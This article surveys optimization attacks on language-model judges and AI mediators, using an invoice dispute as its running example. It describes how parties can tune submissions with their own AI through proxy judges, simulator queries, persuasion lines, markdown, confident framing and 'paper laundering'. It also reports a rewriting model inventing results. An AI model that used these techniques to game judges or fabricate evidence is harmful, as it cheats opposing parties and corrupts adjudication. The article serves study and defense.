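# Optimization attacks on language-model judges by parties using their own AI

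## What does it mean to tune a submission to an AI mediator?

An optimization attack on a language-model judge is a party's attempt to get a better verdict by adjusting the text it submits, usually with its own AI. A language-model judge is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that someone has prompted to score a text, compare texts or pick a winner. Developers use such judges to benchmark new models, and Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, point to tools that apply them to real candidates' written exams. Dispute-resolution firms have begun to build language models into arbitration and mediation, where the parties can gain or lose money depending on how the model interprets their texts.

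Tuning can be slight or extreme. Someone who asks a chatbot to make a complaint letter clearer is tuning it slightly. Someone who generates thousands of variants with an AI, scores them with a copy of the judge and keeps the highest scorer is tuning it much more heavily, and may end up with a text that wins for reasons unrelated to the merits.

Suppose a homeowner and a contractor disagree over a $10,000 invoice. The contractor has tiled a kitchen and a bathroom and wants the full amount. The homeowner has paid nothing, because some of the tiling is uneven and the job ran three weeks late. They agree to use a model as mediator. It reads a written statement and supporting documents from each of them and proposes a figure between zero and $10,000. If either refuses the figure, the likely next step is small claims court. With their plain first drafts, the model would propose $7,000. If a better-tuned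 statement moves that figure by one percentage point of the invoice, the change is worth $100 to one of them and costs the other $100.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). What makes it a judge is the prompt template, a fixed text with empty slots for the material under judgment. The operator of the system writes it. For the invoice, a template might run like this:

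> You are a neutral mediator. Weigh the contract and the two statements below, and propose the amount the homeowner should pay, from 0 to 10,000. Contract: {contract}. Contractor's statement: {statement A}. Homeowner's statement: {statement B}. Amount:

Software pastes each party's text into its slot in the prompt, sends the prompt to the model and extracts the number from the reply. The contractor doesn't write the instructions, but the model receives the contractor's words in the same stream of text, and each word can shift the probabilities of the tokens the model outputs. Tuning a submission means choosing its words for their effect on those probabilities.

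Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of security research on such judges, write the arrangement as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

Here X is the text or texts being judged, and C is the context (the instructions, criteria and any worked examples). P_θ is the model with learned parameters θ, and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking, a choice or a written rationale. The party controls part of X, while the operator controls C and picks the model. Judging a case does not change θ, so a wording that works will keep working unless the operator changes the model or the template. Operators often also process the raw reply, for example by averaging several runs to reduce randomness.

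The number of texts in X sets the format. With one text the judge does pointwise scoring: it gives that text a grade on a fixed scale. The simplest way to get the grade is to take whatever number the model prints. Where the operator can see the model's token probabilities, there is a finer method, which Raina and colleagues use for most of their judges. It multiplies each possible score by the probability the model assigns to it and adds up the results:

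Expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

K is the highest score on the scale, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a five-point grader gives the contractor's statement probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20% for the scores one to five. The most likely printed grade is 4, and the expected score is 3.6. The contractor then rewrites a paragraph, and the probabilities change to 2%, 5%, 18%, 45% and 30%. The most likely printed grade is still 4, but the expected score rises to 3.96. A party can tell that the rewrite helped if it sees the probabilities, but probably not if it sees only the printed grade.

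With two texts the judge does pairwise comparison and picks the better one. Models tend to favor a text for its position in the prompt, so careful operators run each comparison twice, once in each order, and average. If F(A, B) is the probability the model gives to the first text being better when A comes first, then the probability that A beats B is:

p(A beats B) = ½ × [F(A, B) + (1 − F(B, A))]

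Suppose the model prefers A with probability 0.70 when A comes first, and prefers B with probability 0.60 when B comes first. Averaged over both orders, A's probability of winning is 0.55, so most of its apparent lead came from its place in the prompt. With more candidates, a text's score is its average probability of winning against the others.

The invoice mediator reads two texts, as a pairwise judge does, but returns a number on a scale, as a pointwise judge does. Its operator could still use averaging, by running the dispute twice with the statements in opposite orders and proposing the midpoint of the two results.

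### Graders, arbitrators and mediators

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) defines mediation as a voluntary and private process in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own settlement. An AI mediator takes over some or all of that neutral role. It may propose a settlement figure, but the figure has no force until both sides accept it. An arbitrator, by contrast, hears both sides and issues a binding decision. The judges that Raina and colleagues worked with were graders, which scored summaries and chat replies against a standard. A grader judges the text itself, whereas a party's statement to a mediator about a tiling job is only an account of the job.

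The best-known deployment is an arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the main US providers of private dispute resolution, announced its launch on November 3, 2025, in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association opened it to two-party construction disputes argued on paper, without a hearing. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, both sides first submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarizes these, and the parties check and correct the summaries. It then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and issues. The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award. Each party can address the system in its own words twice, in its original statement and in its corrections to the summary, and could tune both.

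The tool has seen little use so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's review from May, reports that it had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35% or more and resolution 20–25% faster, but the savings figures it quoted that spring can hardly have rested on many finished cases. It expected to extend the tool to other kinds of case later in the year.

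California has since limited this kind of system. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom approved Senate Bill 574, which bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Lawyers at Reed Smith, in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), had read an earlier draft as excluding the AAA's tool from California-based arbitrations. The AAA says a human always decides the case, so the law's effect on its tool may depend largely on whether having AI draft an award counts as delegating part of the decision. A categorical ban on AI in arbitration could also conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, as the law professor David Horton argued in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

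Adri, an AI mediator from the startup Dyspute.ai, is a closer match for the invoice dispute. It interviews each party in a private chat and then drafts a first, non-binding settlement proposal. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) reports that the company considers Adri best suited to two-party disputes under $25,000, which would include the $10,000 invoice. Adri is also at an early stage. The company has moved from selling to consumers to selling to mediation providers, and its pilot programs with those providers were only starting to produce case data when Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* profiled it.

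Courts have begun with more modest tools. Since December 2, 2025, parties before Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals have been able to use a generative AI tool that summarizes the issues, arguments and evidence in their dispute (Mothership, *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts*, 2025). The tool helps them prepare, but the tribunal still decides the case.

### The party's problem, stated formally

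Write x₀ for the contractor's honest first draft, y for the homeowner's statement, and J(C, x, y) for the figure the model proposes when it reads x and y under the template C. The contractor's problem is then:

choose x from S(x₀) to maximize E[J(C, x, y)]

S(x₀) is the set of texts the contractor may submit in place of the first draft, and E is the expected value. The contractor needs an expected value because the model's output varies from run to run, the homeowner's statement may still be unknown, and the contractor may be guessing at the model and the template. The homeowner has the same problem but wants the lowest expected figure.

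The most important part of this definition is S(x₀), the set of permitted rewrites. Raina and colleagues limit the size of the change. Their attacker may add only a short phrase to the original, and some measure of how different the two texts look to a person must stay under a threshold. That suits a cheat who wants to escape notice, but a disputant has no need to keep the wording close to a draft that nobody else has seen. The natural limit for a disputant is presentation-only rewriting, in which the framing and wording can change freely while the facts, data and evidence stay the same. The contractor may open with the signed quote instead of the delay, cut a rambling paragraph, or adopt the tone of a surveyor's report, but may not shorten the delay from three weeks to one. Leaving the delay out also breaks the rule, even if every remaining sentence is true, because the mediator would then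 be working from different facts. Without any such limit, the problem becomes one of lying, which long predates language models.

For a mediator the formula needs one amendment, because the homeowner can say no. If the contractor expects to clear some amount v by going to court, the quantity to maximize is:

E[ a × J + (1 − a) × v ]

where a is the probability that the homeowner accepts the figure J. Say v is $5,000. A proposal of $7,000 that the homeowner would accept nine times in ten is worth $6,800 to the contractor. A proposal of $9,000 with a three-in-ten chance of acceptance is worth only $6,200. The contractor therefore wants a figure that is high and that the homeowner will still sign. A binding arbitrator leaves out that brake, and the first formula applies as it stands.

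### What the party can see and try

How well a party can solve this problem depends on how much of J it can observe. The strongest position is white-box access, where the party has the judge's weights, the learned numbers that make up θ. This can happen when the operator runs a publicly downloadable model and the party knows which one. The party can then run the judge on its own machine as often as it likes, read the exact probabilities and calculate which changes of wording would raise them.

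With black-box access, the party can only send text and read the reply. How much it learns depends on what the reply contains. Some services return token probabilities, which show small gains like the move from 3.6 to 3.96 above. Others return only the printed answer. When Raina and colleagues ran their experiments, the interface to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave no probabilities, so they had to use plain scores for that model. The number of tries also matters, because queries cost money and many near-identical submissions could arouse suspicion.

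The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* gives parties something close to black-box access on request. One party uploads the materials for both sides and receives a simulated, non-binding decision without a human arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in March that the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as its AI Arbitrator, and the product's page gives August as the launch date. Its stated purpose, a legitimate one, is to help legal teams judge the strength of a case before filing. The law firm Dechert suggests that interested practitioners consider using a simulator to test what the AI Arbitrator can do. But a party could also upload a statement, note the result, reword the statement and upload it again. The simulation differs from a real case because the party has to supply its opponent's arguments itself, and because a human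 arbitrator can overrule the AI's draft in the real case.

A party with the least access cannot query the judge at all and may not know which model it is. It can still tune the text against a proxy judge, a model it can query freely, and submit the result. Raina and colleagues design their attack around this situation. The party hopes that models with similar training data, training methods and architectures will have similar weaknesses, so that text tuned on one also works on another. Researchers call this transfer.

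The homeowner and the contractor are probably near this lowest level. They know the platform's name, each gets one real submission, and neither has seen the template. But each has a chatbot, a draft, and enough information to write a mediator's prompt much like the one above and ask the chatbot what figure it would propose.

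## What do language-model judges reward besides the merits?

A judge is biased when something other than the merits affects its verdict. Researchers test for bias by keeping the merits the same and changing a single feature, such as the order of two texts or the length of one of them. If that feature affects the verdict and the homeowner or the contractor can change it too, that party can use it to influence the mediator's figure.

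Lianmin Zheng and colleagues began the catalogue of biases in 2023, when they published MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots with GPT-4 as the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, credits MT-Bench with popularizing language-model judges, because GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also reported that judges favor answers in certain positions in the prompt, longer answers and their own output. Later researchers added a bias toward authority. Some of these biases have since shrunk a great deal, and a few have reversed in some models.

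### Position

In the simplest test of position bias, the judge compares two identical texts, so any preference must come from their order. Soumik ran this test on five models from 2024 and 2025, and the first slot's win rate never exceeded the second's by more than 0.04. But identical texts are an easy case, because the judge can call a tie.

When two texts differ, a judge can be tested for position bias by swapping them and checking whether the verdict stays the same. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 judges on MT-Bench answers and measured how far one slot's win rate was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, for which one slot won about 69% of the time. Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5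 Flash both had strong position bias but almost always repeated their verdicts.

Judges did worse on other benchmarks. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped in only 64.8% of comparisons. Position bias can also depend on the material being judged. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judgments of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. Norman and colleagues had measured a deviation of only 0.041 for the same model on chat answers. None of these studies tested judges on two sides of a dispute.

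Order may matter partly because it affects how the model reads. *Tampered ML* (2026) paired machine-learning papers with copies that contained a planted flaw. The model often picked the sound paper in one order and the flawed one in the other. When it was right in only one order, its written reasons usually named the flaw, so it had not just guessed. A mediator could likewise notice a flaw in the homeowner's account when it reads that account second but miss the flaw when it reads the account first.

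Reasoning before answering seems to reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that write out long reasoning are almost immune, although its tests used multiple-choice and multi-document questions. Norman and colleagues predicted a deviation below 0.05 for three such models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction.

A null model, which returns the same fixed answer to every question, has exploited position bias on automatic leaderboards. A disputant usually can't, because the operator's template decides whose statement comes first. If the template puts the claimant first, the contractor might get that position by filing before the other party, but wouldn't know whether it helps. Averaging over both orders removes most of the effect.

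### Length and layout

A party has full control over the length of what it submits. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) traces the preference for longer answers to reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. Early reward models learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text added nothing. GPT-4 as a judge also favored longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality, which raised wordy models on leaderboards.

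In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues published a correction for one of those leaderboards, AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. Their method, length-controlled scoring, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form:

log-odds of beating the baseline = θ + φ × L + ψ × d

Here θ is the model's strength, L is how much longer its answer is (on a compressed scale), and d is the difficulty of the question. The coefficients φ and ψ measure how much length and difficulty matter. The corrected win rate is the one the formula gives when L is zero. Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 0.8, L is 0.5 and difficulty has no effect. The log-odds are then 0.6, a win rate of 65%. With L at zero they are 0.2, a win rate of 55%, so length accounts for ten percentage points of the original win rate. But the regression doesn't separate padding from substance,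 so a model whose answers were longer because they had more substance would lose credit too.

Soumik's test separates the two. For 50 questions, a model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
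|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. The five judges each preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

Norman and colleagues found much less evidence that judges favor length. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and the correlation stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.0025, although the same model strongly favored padding in Soumik's test. The results probably differ because Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which vary in many ways besides length, while Soumik changed little except the length. Soumik's test, though small, is therefore the better guide to whether padding a statement would help a disputant.

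Some newer models favor brevity. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is one sign of this, and results from reward models are another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often these models picked the correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. The older DeBERTa model did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. For the more recent AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. People also prefer longer answers, so only part of a judge's preference for length is a distortion. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%.

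For the contractor, then, leaving out a relevant fact to save space is likely to cost something with any judge, but padding is a gamble unless the contractor knows the model. (Some attack algorithms remove the guesswork by learning from the judge's replies which bias to exploit.)

Layout had a larger effect than length in Soumik's experiments, which gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown (markup for headings, bullets and bold type). Four of the five judges strongly favored markdown, with scores from +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are a small sample, but the gap is wide. A disputant can add headings and bullets in a minute, though a platform that takes statements through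 a plain text box may strip them out.

### Authority and persuasion

Endorsements are hard to study in a dispute because they can be evidence. The view of a surveyor who has inspected the tiles, for example, ought to count. Mathematics is a cleaner setting for an experiment because an expert's approval doesn't make a wrong answer right.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on 14 language-model judges. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, which people checked. They then inserted persuasive lines into the solutions and asked the judges to score each one for correctness from 0 to 5. They published detailed results for four judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), which gives 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique.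 Their averages include only the combinations in which the score rose. The last column of the table averages all 24.

| Technique | What the inserted line does | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change, all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says the judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to repay the writer's effort | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
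| Identity | Says the solution fits the judge's own values | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Says an expert validated the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Says most people agree | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

These effects are small. A 3% rise on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. The judges' failure to catch the errors mattered far more, since they gave the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5 before any persuasion. Some techniques also backfired on a stronger judge. Claiming expert validation raised GPT-3.5's scores on all six benchmarks, by 3.3% to 6.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's on five of them. Claiming majority support lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six.

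Combining two techniques raised scores more than using one. With Qwen 2.5 14B as judge, consistency plus identity raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions, adding the consistency line to one side raised that side's win rate from 36% to 42%. The other side's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from pairs that had been ties.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that models pick up these responses from human conversation, where people repay effort and defer to experts. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make things worse, because the persuasive line often became part of its reasoning. All 14 judges date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer models may react differently.

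The apparent author of a text can also affect the judgment. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found judges ranked texts by author label, with experts first, then humans, then language models, and unknown authors last. Under the rule against changing the facts, a disputant may cite only real credentials. The contractor may mention twenty years in the trade if that is true, but may not invent an inspection.

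The effect of tone is harder to isolate. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) simulated academic peer review and counted negative words, such as those about risks and limitations, in the papers' abstracts. AI reviewers gave human-written papers lower scores as the count rose. AI-written papers kept an upbeat tone however many such words they contained, and their scores rose with the count. These are only correlations, and papers about risks may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the contractor would do better to describe the three-week delay in a calm, constructive sentence than in an apologetic one.

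### Self-preference

If the contractor's chatbot and the mediator run on the same model, the mediator will read prose much like its own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognize their own summaries to some degree, and that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. They argued that recognition contributes to the preference.

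The most direct evidence that this could matter to ordinary people comes from hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed the summary from each and had a model write a new one of normal length from the rest of the résumé. The same model then saw both summaries in random order and chose the one it judged stronger.

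The researchers measured bias as the gap between how often a judge chose its own text and how often it chose the human's. After they controlled for features of the writing, the gap for the larger models was 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it chose its own version about 91% of the time. Small models had much smaller gaps, and one showed no preference for its own text.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting four résumés for interviews from a pool of ten, which held a human-written version and an AI version for each of five people. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

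A model writing a new summary could include facts that the applicant's own summary left out, so a judge that preferred the new one might be rewarding its content. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the model only polished the existing summary. The preference was weaker overall, but for some models the gap still exceeded 90 points.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 human-written submissions to a leading machine-learning conference and had an AI system write papers on the same keywords. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. An AI reviewer, DeepSeek-R1, gave the AI-written papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and the human ones 5.94. In head-to-head comparisons, the AI-written paper won 66% of the time and the human one 26%, with the rest tied.

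Li and colleagues then asked people to judge the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. The human judges chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. These figures can't be generalized to all 100 pairs, because the reviewer's errors were likely to cluster in such extreme cases. In a further test, an AI polished the wording of the human papers without changing their content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, close to the acceptance line of 6. Other reviewer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, showed the same patterns, so the advantage doesn't depend on the writer and the judge being the same model.

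### Bias or better writing?

A model that writes better than its rivals should prefer its own work, so a high rate of choosing itself is weak evidence of bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. A fairer measure compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. By that measure, all eight judges still favored their own answers, by varying amounts.

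In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions where a judge voted for its own answer even though its rival's was better, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a different model. If the judge voted for the substitute nearly as often, a preference for its own text couldn't explain the original vote. A more likely explanation is that a model that can't solve a problem also can't tell which solution is right. This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experiments that they reproduced, including Panickssery's.

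To control for quality, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it firmly chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favored their own text, nine favored other models' text, and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

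Chae and colleagues tested judges for self-preference without using prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so writing style could not reveal who had made the picks. The models then scored one another's picks without knowing whose they were. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the picks and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average preference for a model's own picks was +0.003 on a seven-point scale. But when the picks were labeled, judges gave about 4.9 to those labeled as their own and about 4.5 to comparable picks labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

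Models still show some preference for their own text after these controls, but it is smaller than early reports suggested, and its direction varies from model to model. The contractor would therefore gain little by trying to guess which model runs the mediator.

Most of these controlled studies compared one AI's work with another's, whereas the résumé and peer-review experiments compared AI text with human text and found much larger gaps. Better writing must explain part of those gaps, but it doesn't explain why judges disagreed with people about the 15 research papers, or why GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own résumé summaries when human annotators thought the applicant's was better.

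The contractor benefits from a higher figure whatever its cause, but the cause matters more to the homeowner. If the mediator proposes a higher figure because the contractor's AI-edited statement made the facts easier to follow, the homeowner can respond with a clearer statement. If the mediator simply favors AI prose, the homeowner is penalized for writing without help and can recover the loss only by using a chatbot too.

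## How much does a single AI rewrite raise a judge's score?

The easiest way to tune a text is to paste it into a chatbot, ask for a better version and submit the result. The best measurements of how much this raises scores come from peer review, where an AI reviewer can score a paper before and after a rewrite. The research stays the same, so any change in the score comes from the text or from chance. Most of these studies use papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and score them from 1 to 10, with 6 just above the bar for acceptance.

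Polishing raised scores by a quarter of a point in the test by Li and colleagues in *LLM-REVal*. In larger experiments from 2026, the average gain ranged from zero to about half a point, and much of the difference depended on which model rewrote the text and which one judged it.

### Laundering a whole paper

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, use the term "paper laundering" for a cosmetic rewrite that raises an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. They picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had an AI reviewer assess each one. They then gave a second model the paper's full source, the review and the score, and asked for a version that would earn a 10. The second model rewrote each paper once, and nobody edited the result. Laundering a paper cost about $0.25.

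Four versions of the prompt, two rewriting models and three reviewers made 24 combinations. Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was a better launderer than GPT-5.1. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, which fits the self-preference described above, since both rewriters were GPT models. With every reviewer, more scores rose than fell. An earlier draft of the study, with GPT-5.1 as the only rewriter, had a mean gain of 0.28, with 42% to 48% of papers improving and very few getting worse. (Those figures come from an AI-written review of the draft, which Baumann and colleagues reprint.)

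To check whether the papers had really improved, the researchers counted changes in hedging and emphasis words. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29, and it added 34 emphasis words such as "robust" and removed 23. They also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the edits were stylistic, but the rewriter also made things up. It added a section of invented accuracy figures to one paper and a theorem with no proof to another. The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to fix every weakness and add missing content, even though the model could not run experiments.

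That is good evidence that an AI reviewer's score can rise when the science hasn't improved. It is weaker evidence of how much an honest rewrite would gain, because an unknown part of the 0.45 came from false content. If the contractor gave a chatbot the same prompt, along with a complaint that the statement lacked evidence about the tiles, the chatbot might well make up an inspection.

### Rewriting only the abstract

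Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, left the body of each paper alone and changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the tokens. Their main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by people and half by AI. They compared three strategies:

- **Meaning-preserving:** a paraphrase that should say exactly the same thing, with a model checking that it does.
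- **Rewriting:** a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, which can select and order the content differently but must stay faithful to it.
- **Overclaiming:** a version that plays up the paper's contribution, perhaps beyond what the paper supports.

For each paper and strategy, the researchers usually generated 20 versions rather than a single rewrite, in five rounds of four. They had a model review each version six times and kept the best. The process took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

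An attack counted as a success if the average of eight reviews rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. With the best of the three strategies chosen for each paper, about 38% of attacks succeeded. Successful attacks raised the score by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the other papers' scores didn't change, the average gain across all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. Chance also accounts for some of the successes. With three strategies per paper, and a 5% chance that a useless one passes the test, up to 14% of papers could count as successes by luck. On the looser criterion that the average score rose at all, the success rate was over 60%, but a useless rewrite would meet that criterion almost half the time, and each paper had three chances.

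Rewriting from a summary worked best of the three strategies with both reviewers, by a wide margin with GPT-5.4 Mini and a narrower one with Gemini. A faithful abstract with better-chosen emphasis therefore did better than an exaggerated one, which is encouraging for a disputant who wants to keep to the facts.

The effect was weaker on 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text. The rewriting strategy succeeded on four of them with Gemini and on one with GPT-5.4 Mini. A party to a small dispute doesn't face this limit, because it can rewrite its whole statement.

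### Six ways to reframe the same paper

Neither of these studies isolates the kind of change that affects the score. For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly over six bands of human ratings. The models rewrote each submission along six dimensions of rhetoric, in both a positive and a negative direction. For example, one rewrite would state the paper's novelty more assertively and another more cautiously. If both versions score higher than the original, the cause is probably rewriting in general, while a gap between the two versions shows the effect of the rhetoric.

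Five AI reviewers scored 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals and some combined and repeated rewrites. The table gives the average change in score from the original, across both rewriters, all reviewers and two review prompts.

| Dimension | What the positive version does | Positive version | Negative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Stresses the comparisons the paper reports | +0.29 | −0.30 |
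| Novelty stance | States supported claims more assertively | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope framing | Describes the findings more broadly, within what they support | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Contribution salience | Lists and signposts the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical register | Uses more formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Linguistic complexity | Uses more sophisticated words and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

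Evidence framing mattered most, and fancier vocabulary made almost no difference. For novelty and scope, caution cost more than boldness gained.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry when only a paper's confidence varied. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR papers, and six AI reviewers scored them. All six preferred the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference, accepting 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged one. Compared with the original papers, however, the hedged versions scored significantly lower with all six reviewers, while the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. Most authors already write with enough confidence, so making a paper sound more confident gains little.

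The choice of models mattered about as much as the rhetoric. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.8's positive rewrites gained about twice as much as GPT-5.5's. When Claude Sonnet 5 was the reviewer, it scored the average rewrite about 0.2 points below the original, whichever model wrote the rewrite. A strict prompt told reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The prompt lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did little to protect against positive rewrites, which still gained 0.18 points, compared with 0.14 under the standard prompt.

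The researchers also had models apply all six positive changes at once. Opus 4.8's rewrites raised scores by 0.29 under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one, while GPT-5.5's raised them by less than 0.05. When Opus 4.8 repeated the process on its own output, the total gains reached 0.41 and 0.62, and a third round added little. Having the rewriting model review its first draft and revise it in response did no better than a second pass without a review. The feedback came from the rewriter, not from the reviewer whose score counted, and systems that learn from that reviewer do better.

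A paper's first score predicted a good deal of the change. The combined rewrite raised papers that an AI reviewer had first scored from 1 to 3 by an average of 1.42 points, and lowered those it had first scored from 8 to 10 by 0.88. Regression to the mean may explain some of this, so weak papers don't necessarily benefit most from rewriting. A very low score is partly bad luck, and a second review will tend to be higher even if the text hasn't changed. Most versions in this study got only one review from each reviewer under each prompt, and reviews vary a lot from run to run. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had models review the same paper ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is more than most rewrites gain.

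The contractor could easily mistake chance for improvement. Suppose a chatbot playing the mediator proposes $6,600 for the first draft and $7,100 for the rewrite. The rewrite may have helped, or the first figure may have been low by chance. Running each version ten times and comparing the averages would better show whether the rewrite helped.

### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

Perhaps the higher score is deserved because the rewrite is better written. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) offers some support for this. Its human readers tended to prefer AI-improved scientific text, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. In *LLM-REVal*, people checked 174 criticisms that revising the text could have addressed and found that AI revision had made improvements on 81 of them.

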